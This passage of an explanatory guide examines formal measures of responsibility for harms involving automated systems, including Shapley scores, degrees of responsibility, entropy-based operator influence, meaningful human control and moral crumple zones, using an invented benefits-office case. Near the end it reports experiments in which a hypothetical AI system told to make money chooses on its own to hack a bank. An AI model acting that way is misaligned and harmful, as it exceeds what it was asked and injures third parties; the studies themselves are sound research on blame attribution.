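| Caseworker, engineers, office | Engineers |
| Office, engineers, caseworker | Engineers |
| Caseworker, office, engineers | Engineers |
| Office, caseworker, engineers | Engineers |

The engineers bring about the harm in four of the six orders, so their share is 2/3. The caseworker and the office each have a share of 1/6.

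The Banzhaf index gives equal weight to every combination of what the other parties might have done, regardless of order. For the engineers there are four combinations: both checks work, only the caseworker fails, only the office fails, or both fail. The defect makes the difference in the last three, so the engineers score 3/4. The caseworker's miss makes a difference in only one of her four combinations, when the defect is present and the office has kept the reviewer. She scores 1/4, and so does the office.

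| Measure | Engineers | Caseworker | Office | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| But-for difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

All four measures rank the engineers first, but they differ on whether the caseworker bears any responsibility. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such scores, considers the principle that a party's score should equal the difference that removing the party would make. As the table shows, neither the Shapley value nor the Banzhaf index satisfies this principle. That is hardly a defect here, since the but-for difference assigns no responsibility to either the caseworker or the office.

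A more serious difficulty is that the Shapley and Banzhaf scores average over imaginary situations, some of them quite unlike what happened. *FunnelAudit* (2026) compares both with degrees of responsibility in recommender systems, which choose what to show to users. The scores were closely correlated, at about 0.85 to 0.97. When the question was why a system had shown an item, the part with the highest Shapley score bore some responsibility in at least 96 per cent of incidents, and the part with the highest Banzhaf score did in at least 87 per cent. That is good enough for deciding which parts of a system to inspect first, but not for accusing someone, because in the remaining incidents the highest-scoring part bore no responsibility.

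### Outcomes that depend partly on chance

The benefits case assumes that a check always works if somebody carries it out. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to cases in which doing the right thing might not have helped. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, and neither brakes. They collide unless at least one of them stops. If the first car had braked, it would still have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the second car a 0.6 chance. So even if both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

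As before, the calculation starts from proper conduct and switches the cars one at a time. If the first car switches first, it raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6. If it switches second, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 1. Its degree is the average of those two increases, (0.48 + 0.8)/2 = 0.64. The second car raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.2 if it switches first and from 0.6 to 1 if it switches second, so its degree is (0.08 + 0.4)/2 = 0.24. The two degrees add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 belongs to nobody, because no conduct by either car could have removed that part of the risk.

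Leaving part of the outcome unassigned is an advantage over rules that distribute all of it. It also seems reasonable that the first car scores higher because it was more likely to stop if it braked, if the difference is due to the road. But suppose the second car's owner has let its tyres wear smooth. Her neglect lowers her car's score, because the formula takes each party's ability as given.

The same thing can happen in the benefits office. Suppose that a caseworker with four minutes and no payroll record would spot only 30 per cent of false matches, however hard she tried. In the two orders in which the engineers switch first, they now raise the chance of harm from 0 to 0.7, and whoever switches next adds 0.3. In the other four orders, the engineers add 1. Their share is (0.7 + 0.7 + 4)/6 = 0.9, and the caseworker and the office get 0.3/6 = 0.05 each. The caseworker's share should fall,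 since she could do so little. But the office's share falls too, even though it set the four-minute limit, so an organisation could reduce its share of responsibility for a harm by making its staff's job impossible.

Mu and Najib say that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, and this example supports their caution.

### The cost of acting otherwise, and acting as a group

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018 that a party's blameworthiness should depend on how much an alternative act would have reduced the chance of harm. They discount the blame according to how burdensome the alternative would have been, since the party may have had a good reason for not doing more. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) adapts this idea to decisions that people and software share. In this version, the investigator subtracts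 the chance of harm under the alternative from the chance under the actual choice, treats a negative result as 0, and multiplies by a discount factor of at most 1.

Suppose keeping the second reviewer would have lowered the chance that a false match stopped someone's payment from 0.5 to 0.1, a difference of 0.4. The reviewer costs £40,000 a year, and the investigator decides that nobody could blame the office for refusing to spend £200,000 on this reduction. A simple discount factor is then (200,000 − 40,000)/200,000 = 0.8, and the managers' blameworthiness is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the reviewer cost £160,000, their blameworthiness would be 0.08.

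The discount also helps the caseworker, who might have risked her job by refusing to approve flags. But somebody has to choose the £200,000, and most of the moral judgement lies in deciding how much public money is worth spending to protect people's rent. The result also depends on the baseline. Qi and colleagues compare software assisted by people with people working alone. If clerks without software would wrongly stop three claims in a hundred and the new system wrongly stops two, the office's blameworthiness is 0, even if an affordable second review would have cut the errors to one.

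Comparing one party's options at a time also brings back the problem with but-for causes. The caseworker could not have lowered the chance of harm given that the office had removed the reviewer, and the office could not have lowered it given that she missed the mistake. In 2019 Meir Friedenberg and Halpern proposed starting with the group. The investigator first works out how blameworthy the parties are together, given what they knew, and then divides the blame among them using the Shapley value. If neither the caseworker nor the office could have changed the defect, they could have prevented the harm only together, so each gets half the blame.

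Blaming the managers and the caseworker equally is better than excusing both, but it assumes that either could have got the other to do their part. The managers could have kept the reviewer and told the caseworker to look harder, but the caseworker had no way to bring the reviewer back. An investigator should therefore ask who could have organised the group before dividing its blame equally.

### Whether better conduct lowers the score

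People can change how they act if they know how an inquiry will score them. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes that a party's blame should not increase when it acts in a way that leads to better results while everyone else's conduct stays the same. The Shapley value does not meet this condition.

Suppose ten false matches arrive in a week, after the benefits office has abolished the reviewer. The caseworker helps nobody if she keeps referring files for review, but she can save two claimants by investigating the files herself, which takes longer. With a reviewer in place, her referrals would have saved all ten.

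Suppose she goes on referring files. If she alone had acted better, she would have saved two people. If the office had restored the reviewer first, her referrals would have saved everyone, and she could have added nothing. Her Shapley score is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1. Now suppose she investigates the files herself. With no reviewer, she could not have done better. But if the office had restored the reviewer first, she could have saved eight more people by going back to referrals. Her score is now the average of 0 and 8, which is 4. Investigating the files keeps two people from losing their rent money, but it raises her blame from 1 to 4 and lowers the office's from 9 to 4.

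Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that the Banzhaf index can assign more blame than the total loss, as its total of 5/4 illustrates. Scoring people by their but-for difference rewards better conduct, but it too can assign more blame than the total loss, and it often assigns little where people needed to coordinate. The researchers propose their own rule, which rewards better conduct but leaves some of the blame unassigned. For an inquiry into individuals, assigning too little blame seems better than assigning too much.

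Another of their requirements, useful even to someone who never calculates a score, is that a party should not receive more blame just because the investigator doesn't know exactly what the party did. They name it after William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If the office's logs have gaps, for instance, an investigator can calculate the caseworker's score under each version of events that the evidence allows and report the lowest.

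Chockler and Halpern's formula also has an incentive problem. Suppose the office had also switched off the computer function for cancelling flags, which would have been enough by itself to let the error through. The investigator would then have to change two other facts instead of one before the outcome depended on the missing reviewer. The office's degree of responsibility for abolishing the reviewer would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, so it would have lowered its score by doing a second thing wrong. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the formula so that a party cannot lower its degree by adding to its own acts that would have to change. Similarly, under *AUDITA* (2026), a method for tracing failures among AI agents that message one another, splitting one command into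 three messages that are all needed leaves the sender's score unchanged.

### When the software should have asked for help

Qi and colleagues also offer a rule for individual errors, which needs no arithmetic. They consider systems in which software decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Software might grade most school essays, for example, and send unusual ones to a teacher. (Passing a case on is "flagging" it, which has nothing to do with the flags in the benefits office.) The investigator asks whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake:

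- If not, the error was avoidable. Responsibility lies with the software and with whoever designed the flagging.
- If so, and the software flagged the case, responsibility lies with the person who decided it.
- If so, but the software did not flag the case, responsibility again lies with the software and the designer of the flagging.

The last rule looks odd because asking the teacher would have made no difference. Qi and colleagues defend it by saying that software should always consider whether asking for help could reduce the risk. They therefore measure responsibility against that standard rather than by what the failure to ask caused. This is a sensible way to assess the design, but when applied to a particular essay, it holds someone responsible for a bad grade they did nothing to cause.

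The rule for flagged errors is harder to accept. Qi and colleagues describe these errors as beyond the capabilities of both the person and the software, but assign responsibility for them to the person. If a teacher gave a wrong grade because no teacher could have recognised the essay's source, she lacked the knowledge that blame requires. It would be fairer to require only that she explain the grade. And if software cannot be to blame, the designer's responsibility must be traced to choices such as the confidence threshold above which the software decided alone.

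### The choice of variables

Every formula needs a list of variables, which are the facts that the investigator treats as able to have been different. Chockler and Halpern show that the choice of variables can change the result, using an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. If the investigator records only who threw, both throws are causes and Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If she also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is no longer a cause and Suzy's degree becomes 1. It returns to 1/2 if the investigator rules out the possibility that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses.

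In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that there may be no right model and regards this as a strength of the approach. People who disagree about causes usually disagree about how to describe the situation, and they have to state that disagreement when they build a formal model. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a caseworker whose reputation depends on her Shapley share, which in the benefits case ranges from zero to a third depending on how the investigator describes the office.

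| How the investigator describes the office | Engineers | Caseworker | Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both checks have to work to stop the error | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Either check alone would stop it | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both have to work, but she can spot only 30 per cent of errors | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both have to work, and she missed this one because of the office's time limit | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

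The second row fits the original benefits case, in which the second reviewer opened every flagged file without waiting for a referral. All three failures are then but-for causes, so the parties share responsibility equally. An investigator can determine whether the first or second row applies by finding out how the office worked.

The last row may describe the same office as the first, but here the investigator counts the time limit among the things the office could have changed. With more time the caseworker would have spotted the mistake, and with a reviewer in place somebody would have acted on it. The office could therefore have prevented the harm by itself, but the caseworker could not have prevented it without the office. This seems the best of the four descriptions if the evidence shows that the time limit made her miss the mistake. It also corrects the perverse result in the row above.

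Changing one fact while holding the others fixed can also mislead, because people react to one another. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in his employer's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because she sees him do this. Standard definitions make the antidote a cause of the employer's survival, although there would have been no poison without it. Similarly, a caseworker may skim her files because she believes that somebody will check them after her. An investigator who imagines the office without a reviewer should ask whether the caseworker would then have read more carefully. In simulated card games, correcting for such dependencies changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the method.

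The order of decisions matters for the same reason. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes three factories that each choose a lake in which to dump a pollutant. If they choose at the same time, without knowing what the others will do, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for what happens to the fish. If they choose in turn, the last factory can see the others' choices, and in some sequences it alone is responsible, though in others still no factory is individually responsible. A list of failures without dates would not show that the managers abolished the review months before the caseworker opened the file.

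### Redundancy, weight and fault

A person's degree of responsibility shrinks as more people fail. If Mr B had won 1,001–0, each voter's degree would have been 1/501. If ten checks all had to work and all ten failed, each checker's degree would be 1/10. The two assassins who independently shoot the mayor would each score 1/2, though each is fully responsible for her death. An organisation in which everybody is careless would thus produce low scores for everyone, and the problem of many hands would remain. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American injury law often refuses to reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because of another's. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, and that name would answer most of the objection. A low score usefully shows that fixing one failure would not have been enough, but it doesn't mean that the failure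 was minor.

The formula also ignores the size of a contribution. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish and another dumps 100 pounds on a porch that can bear 999, and it collapses. Many people would hold the first person more responsible, but removing either load would have saved the porch, so each has a degree of 1. (The paper gives 1/2, which doesn't follow from its own definition.) Chockler and Halpern suggest dividing the weight of a party's act by that weight plus the weight of the other facts that must change. But no other fact has to change here, so both people still score 1. The suggestion works for a weaker porch that either load alone would have broken, where the scores are 900/1,000 and 100/1,000.

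The most serious objection to these measures is that causal influence is not the same as fault. Every measure applied to the original three failures gives the caseworker and the office the same score, because their failures play the same part in the causal structure. Yet the office's managers had heard a warning, while the caseworker had four minutes and no payroll record.

A blameless person can score even higher. The claimant would not have lost any benefits if she had never applied for them, so her application is a but-for cause and has a degree of 1. If the investigator adds it to the list, the Shapley shares become 5/12 for the claimant, 5/12 for the engineers, and 1/12 each for the caseworker and the office. This result is unacceptable because the claimant had every right to apply, but the arithmetic doesn't take that into account. An investigator should therefore first decide who failed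 in a duty, and list only those failures.

Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter morally. By their definition, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done. Their degree of blame accounts for ignorance, and the cost discount accounts for some excuses. Neither accounts for a person's duties, so a manager who ignored a warning and a passer-by who overheard it could receive the same score.

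### How the formulas compare with people's judgments

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgments of responsibility match the formulas. In an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises, groups of players counted triangles, and participants then rated each player's responsibility for the group's result. Chockler and Halpern's approach predicted the ratings better than two rivals, a simple but-for test and a rule that scored players by how far their counts were from the right answer. People therefore seem to hold someone partly responsible when one or two changes would have made her decisive. The game was a fair test of how people judge causal structure, but it didn't test how they judge duties, because the players all had the same job and none of them had ignored a warning or set another player's time limit.

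Later work added factors that the game left out. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) argued that people consider both how close a person came to making the difference and how important the person's contribution seemed beforehand. Langenhoff, Tenenbaum, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) modelled judgments of responsibility as a combination of the person's causal role and what the action suggests about their character. On both accounts, a formula based only on how many facts would have to change for someone to make the difference explains just part of how people judge responsibility.

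The equal scores for the caseworker and the office look especially doubtful given the findings of *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026). Across three experiments, people assigned more responsibility to those who could influence others in the group, and even more to those who knew what effect they might have. The managers influenced how the caseworker worked, and they knew about the false matches.

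People also expect a good measure of responsibility to reflect how reliable a cause is. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a traveller in the desert whom two enemies try to kill, one with cyanide and one by depriving him of water. Intuitively, the poisoner is less responsible if the cyanide works only some of the time. Measures that use probabilities, such as Mu and Najib's, can reflect this difference, but a count of k or a test that only determines whether something was a cause cannot.

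Experiments with artificial intelligence give mixed support to the formulas. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people supervising a system rated the supervisor's moral responsibility lower when only one action was available than when there were two, four or six. Increasing the number from two to six made no significant difference. This is roughly what a counterfactual measure predicts, since only a person with more than one option could have acted otherwise. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a case in which one party tells a second to make money and the second decides to hack into banks. Participants attributed more causality and blame to whichever party did the hacking, human or machine. They also regarded a distant developer as highly causal, which fits the high scores that the formulas give the engineers. But they judged a human to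 be more of a cause than an AI system that did the same thing, a difference that the causal formulas do not justify.

If a formula agrees with ordinary judgment, that is therefore good evidence that it captures part of what people mean by responsibility, but weaker evidence that it is fair. People's judgments sometimes depart from the formulas for reasons that an inquiry should consider. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), for example, mock jurors' comparisons of fault followed each party's obligation and capacity to prevent the harm as well as its causal role. But a tendency to see more causation in a human's act than in the same act by a machine would unfairly count against the caseworker in any dispute over whether she or the software caused the error. An investigator can guard against this tendency by working out the causal structure before asking anyone whom they blame.

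## Measuring how much influence the operator had

Chockler and Halpern's score, 1/(k+1), measures a person's responsibility for one past event. It can't show whether an operator's supervision usually makes any difference. If caseworkers at the invented benefits office approve nearly every flag, their approval may be a formality, and it would be odd to treat it as the decision. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to measure the operator's influence from a record of many decisions.

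### The uncertainty that the machine leaves

Their score uses entropy, which measures how hard something is to predict. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, because an observer needs the answer to one yes-or-no question to learn how it landed. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has about 0.47 bits, and one that always lands heads has 0. To calculate entropy, one multiplies the probability of each outcome by its logarithm to base 2, adds up the results and reverses the sign.

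*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) defines the operator's share of causal responsibility as H(X|Y)/H(X), where X is the operator's action and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the entropy of the operator's action, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the machine's output is known. The share is 1 if knowing the output does not help predict the action, and 0 if the action can be predicted from the output with certainty.

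Suppose the benefits software recommends stopping the payment in half of all files, and a caseworker follows its recommendation 80 per cent of the time, whether it recommends stopping or continuing the payment. She also stops half the payments, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining entropy of her action is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72 bits, and her score is 0.72/1 = 0.72. If she followed the software 95 per cent of the time, she would score 0.29, and at 99 per cent she would score 0.08. The score therefore differs from the share of recommendations she rejects, which is only 20 per cent in the first case.

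Douer and Meyer also work out what a rational operator should score if she combines the machine's output with her own evidence. Her score depends largely on sensitivity, which is how well a person or machine can tell the two kinds of case apart. She should score below 0.2 if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to 0 if it is more than three times as sensitive. If they are equally sensitive, she should score between 0.4 and 0.6 when both are good at the task and between 0.6 and 0.8 when both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

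These figures apply when the machine's designers and the operator weigh each kind of mistake the same way. If they don't, a sensible operator gives less weight to the machine's advice, even when the machine is much better than she is at telling cases apart. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, and her score rises from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 when her priorities differ widely from the designers'. A caseworker who worries about stopping valid payments would have reason to discount software that engineers had tuned to catch every false claim.

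Douer and Meyer conclude that rules requiring a "human in the loop" can be futile. They repeat a well-known example of an operator in an isolated room who authorises a weapon to fire by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. He complies with the rule but contributes nothing, because the light is his only information. If one ignores the time available, their model also gives the same score to an operator who must approve every shot and one who can only veto it. They have similar doubts about European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation can appear to comply by employing someone to approve what the software recommends.

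### Two experiments with students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and defective items were usually taller than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automatic classifier had judged the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. (The paper expands the numerator in the model's formula as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is a misprint for H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of X and Y together.)

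For half of the students, the researchers made the heights overlap so much that nobody could classify the items well by eye. Every student worked with two aids, one correct 69 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent. They judged 100 items with each aid, and the researchers counted only the last 50 to give the students time to learn.

| Student's own ability | Aid | Predicted score | Measured score |
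| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The weak students should have relied almost entirely on the strong aid, but they contributed nearly four times as much as was optimal under the model. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the aid.

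In a second experiment, 30 other students, all in the weak condition, used two strong aids. One was set to give mistakes the same weight as the students' pay did. The other was set so cautiously that it marked 99.6 per cent of defective items red, along with 65 per cent of intact ones. The model predicted scores of 12 per cent with the first aid and 73 per cent with the second, but the students scored 43 and 85 per cent. They treated the cautious aid's red signals almost as they should have, but kept second-guessing its green signals, which were right 99 per cent of the time.

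The correlation between predicted and measured scores across the six conditions was 0.98, but correlation does not account for consistent underestimation, and five of the six predictions were too low. The model predicts well which arrangement will leave the operator with more influence, but it predicts the amount of influence less accurately.

The students judged their own contribution fairly accurately, but their answers depended most on how good they thought the aid was. An investigator who asks a caseworker how much she relied on the software should therefore also ask how good she thought it was. The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that a person using each aid "remains responsible" for the classification. The average was 5.9 for the weak aid. For the strong aid it was 5.0 among strong students and 4.3 among weak ones, so even those with the least to contribute did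 not, on average, reject the statement.

### Scores that mislead

An operator who ignores the machine completely can still get a low score. Suppose half the payments ought to stop, and the software and a caseworker each decide 99 files out of 100 correctly, with unrelated mistakes. The caseworker never looks at the software's recommendation. The two still agree in about 98 files out of 100, because both are nearly always right, and her score is about 0.14. She would have made the same decisions with the software switched off, yet going by the score, the software had most of the influence.

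This happens because the formula measures how well the machine's output predicts the operator's action, and two good judges of the same facts usually agree. Douer and Meyer describe the score as the operator's "unique" contribution, which a designer needs to know when deciding whether a second judge adds anything. But an investigator wants to know whether the caseworker exercised judgment, and for that purpose the score is unfair to competent caseworkers. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin avoid the problem by asking whether a person deciding alone would have made the same error.

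High scores can mislead too. A caseworker who decided every case by coin toss would score 1, because the software's output doesn't predict how a coin will land. One who always did the opposite of the software's recommendation would score 0.

The result also depends on which files the investigator counts. Suppose the software flags one file in ten, and the caseworker sees only those files and approves 99 per cent of the flags. If the investigator counts only the files she saw, she scores 1, because the software's output is always "flag" and so can't help predict which flags she will reject. If the investigator counts all the office's files, including those on which payments continued, she scores about 0.02. The second score is usually more important, because it measures her influence over which claimants in the whole city lose their money, not just over what happens to flagged files.

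A low score also doesn't show whether the operator could not check the machine or did not bother to, but comparing it with the predicted score helps. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the measure to a control-room worker, describes the predicted score as the level of responsibility that a rational person should adopt. If a caseworker with access to the payroll records should have scored 0.5 but scored 0.05, she neglected the check, though her workload may be the cause. If even a diligent caseworker would have scored 0.05, the fault lies in how the office designed the job.

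A more direct test would be to slip files with known errors into the caseworker's queue. A caseworker who judges the files independently will catch many more of the errors than one who copies the software. Airports test screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

### Judging one past decision

An average over hundreds of files cannot establish what happened in the claimant's own file. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept this and propose two further scores for a single decision. For the first, which concerns information, the investigator estimates how likely the danger was from the machine's information alone, from the operator's own information alone, and from both together. She then measures the distance between the combined estimate and each of the other two, using a standard measure for probabilities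 that runs from 0 to 1. The operator's share is the distance between the combined estimate and the machine-only estimate, divided by the sum of the two distances. The second score rates how reasonable the operator's action was, given the combined estimate and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

In their example, one item in five is a real threat. An alarm sounds. Taken alone, the alarm would put the chance of a threat at 72 per cent, and what the operator can see would put it at 1 per cent. Together they imply about 8 per cent. The distance from this combined estimate is 0.58 to the machine's estimate and 0.16 to the operator's, so her share of the influence is just under 0.8. She ignores the alarm, and the threat turns out to be real. Her decision still gets the highest possible score for reasonableness, because ignoring the alarm had the better expected result, even though it would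 go wrong about 8 per cent of the time. Because influence and reasonableness are scored separately, an operator can be found to have had most of the influence over a bad outcome without having decided badly.

Douer and Meyer suggest using the method on cases such as that of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its systems. The chief executive and two senior managers resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was unreasonable depends partly on how often such warnings were false and on what the staff could find out for themselves.

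The new information score is fairer than the entropy measure when the operator and the machine agree. If the operator's evidence and the machine's point equally strongly to the same answer, she scores 0.5. But the score doesn't account for whether she could have obtained more information. The caseworker whose screen hid the payroll record gets 0, and so would a colleague who could have opened the record but didn't.

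The reasonableness score has a technical weakness because it depends on the unit used to measure value. The score is e (about 2.72) raised to the power of minus the difference in expected value between the best available action and the one the operator chose. If her choice was £2 worse than the best one, she scores 0.14 when value is measured in pounds and almost 0 when it is measured in pence. An investigator can rely on whether the score is 1, which means that no available action was better, but should not read much into how far below 1 it falls.

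### Meaningful human control

All these scores are about the person at the screen. People can also control a machine through its design and the limits on its use, without deciding each case. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the political debate over autonomous weapons in the 2010s, in which campaigners wanted more than a human finger on a button. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two conditions, both of which a system must meet:

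- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: people can always trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand the system and her own responsibility for it.

The conditions adapt guidance control, an idea from the philosophy of free will. Someone has guidance control over an action if the action comes from her own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons, even if circumstances would have prevented her from doing anything else.

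The benefits software fails the tracking condition. The office means to stop payments to claimants who hide earnings, but the software responds to a shared name and date of birth, even when other records would show that they belong to two different women. The tracing condition is easier to meet, because the engineers and managers knew about false matches. The caseworker could not meet it in their place, since she did not know how the matching worked and could not see its result. So although she was the only person in the loop, her approval added nothing to meaningful human control.

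In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot. A driver has different kinds of reasons, such as wanting to get home by six and needing to brake for a child. A car may respond well to the first and badly to the second, so an investigator has to specify whose reasons, and which ones, the car should have followed.

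Douer and Meyer propose their entropy score as a measure of meaningful human control. They assume that such control requires the human to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. This is plausible if "the human" includes everyone involved, but their formula counts only the operator. If software reliably followed the office's reasons, the caseworker would have little to correct and her score would be close to 0, though the system might meet both of Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's conditions. A caseworker who decided by tossing coins would score 1 while making the system less responsive to anyone's reasons. The formula also counts the engineers' and managers' influence as the machine's, so a low score for the operator doesn't show that people in general had little control.

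Tracing, one of the two conditions, requires only that some responsible person can be found. It doesn't divide responsibility among several people, and an organisation could satisfy it on paper by naming an official to answer for everything.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and other evidence too little. It can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it. If the caseworker approved the false match because she trusted a risk score of 91 out of 100, many people would call that automation bias.

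The students in Douer and Meyer's experiments made the opposite mistake and trusted a good aid too little. This isn't strong evidence that automation bias is rare at work. The students could see each rectangle and learned at once whether they had judged it correctly, whereas the caseworker can't see the payroll record and may never learn which of her approvals were wrong. The students also believed their task was to compare the two aids, which would encourage anyone to be critical.

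Given her conditions, "bias" may also be the wrong word. A bias is a failure to weigh evidence properly, and she had almost no evidence to weigh against the software's recommendation. An operator who has only the machine's recommendation, and knows that the machine is usually right, may be reasoning correctly when she follows it. An investigator should therefore find out what the operator could have compared the recommendation with before attributing a mistake to her psychology.

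Even where the bias is real, it doesn't count only against the operator. Organisations can plan for mistakes that people are known to make. An office that relies on tired staff to catch rare software errors can foresee that they will miss some, just as a hospital can foresee that nurses will stop reacting to alarms that rarely need a response. The better known the tendency, the weaker the excuse for engineers and managers who treated a human check as a complete safeguard.

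### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in 2016 for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this operator's blame protects the reputation of the machine and its makers. People often apply the term to the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

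The term "crumple zone" combines two claims, that the operator had little control and that she received more blame than she deserved, and an investigator needs evidence for each. Douer and Meyer suggest that their scores could expose such cases. An operator who could have contributed almost nothing but takes most of the blame is a good candidate. But the person nearest to an accident is sometimes badly at fault, and using the term before examining what she did would excuse her too early.

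Elish's argument relies on particular accidents, which can show that operators sometimes take too much blame but not that people tend to blame them. Experiments can test for that tendency. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues gave participants descriptions of imaginary crashes in which a car had killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each either a person or a machine, shared control of the car. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

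This supports Elish in the most important kind of case, because in many accidents with semi-autonomous machines, the machine makes an error and a person then fails to correct it. Awad and his co-authors worry that juries will react too weakly to faults in automated cars. Blaming the machine less because it cannot deserve blame is reasonable only if the missing blame goes to the people who built it and put it on the road. Otherwise the driver takes all the blame, even though at least one other party is also at fault.

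In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado varied how much an AI system decided for itself. Participants read about a user, an AI system and a hacked bank, and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. About 160 people, in three groups of just over 50, read versions with no developer. In a separate study, 159 people read versions in which the developer had also been careless.

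| What happened | User | AI system | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User ordered the hack | 86.7 | 47.4 | Not mentioned |
| User asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | Not mentioned |
| AI chose both the goal and the hack | 49.4 | 73.2 | Not mentioned |
| User ordered the hack, and the developer had ignored a known danger | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User asked for money, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had skipped safety tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

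The first row does not show that people over-blame operators, because that user was a criminal who got the result he requested. The last row is closer to a case of supervision. The developer expected users to watch the system continuously, but this user left it running while he went shopping. People still blamed him least of the three, although they could have made him the crumple zone.

Mentioning the developer seems to have helped the user who had only asked for money. His rating was 36.4, compared with 49.7 in the version without a developer, even though the longer story added a fault on his part. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the rating of the user who ordered the hack did not show a similar drop. But Carro and Lagnado found a similar effect in another study of 160 participants, when they described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned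 the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell to 28.2, although he had done nothing different and nobody had told the participants to divide a fixed amount of blame.

Other results suggest that people judge humans more harshly. When the researchers swapped the roles, the person who chose to hack the bank received a blame score of 93.9, about 20 points more than the AI system received for the same choice. Some of the difference may be justified, since a person can understand why robbing a bank is wrong.

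Earlier studies disagree. Carro and Lagnado cite two in which people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, and one in healthcare that found little difference. Together, the experiments do not support a general rule that people blame operators too much, but they suggest that the operator is at a disadvantage when she and the machine both made mistakes, and that how much she is blamed depends on who else the account mentions. A report on the benefits office that described the caseworker's four minutes in detail but left out the managers' decision to cut the second review would probably make readers blame her more, even if every sentence in it were true.

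## Dividing liability in court

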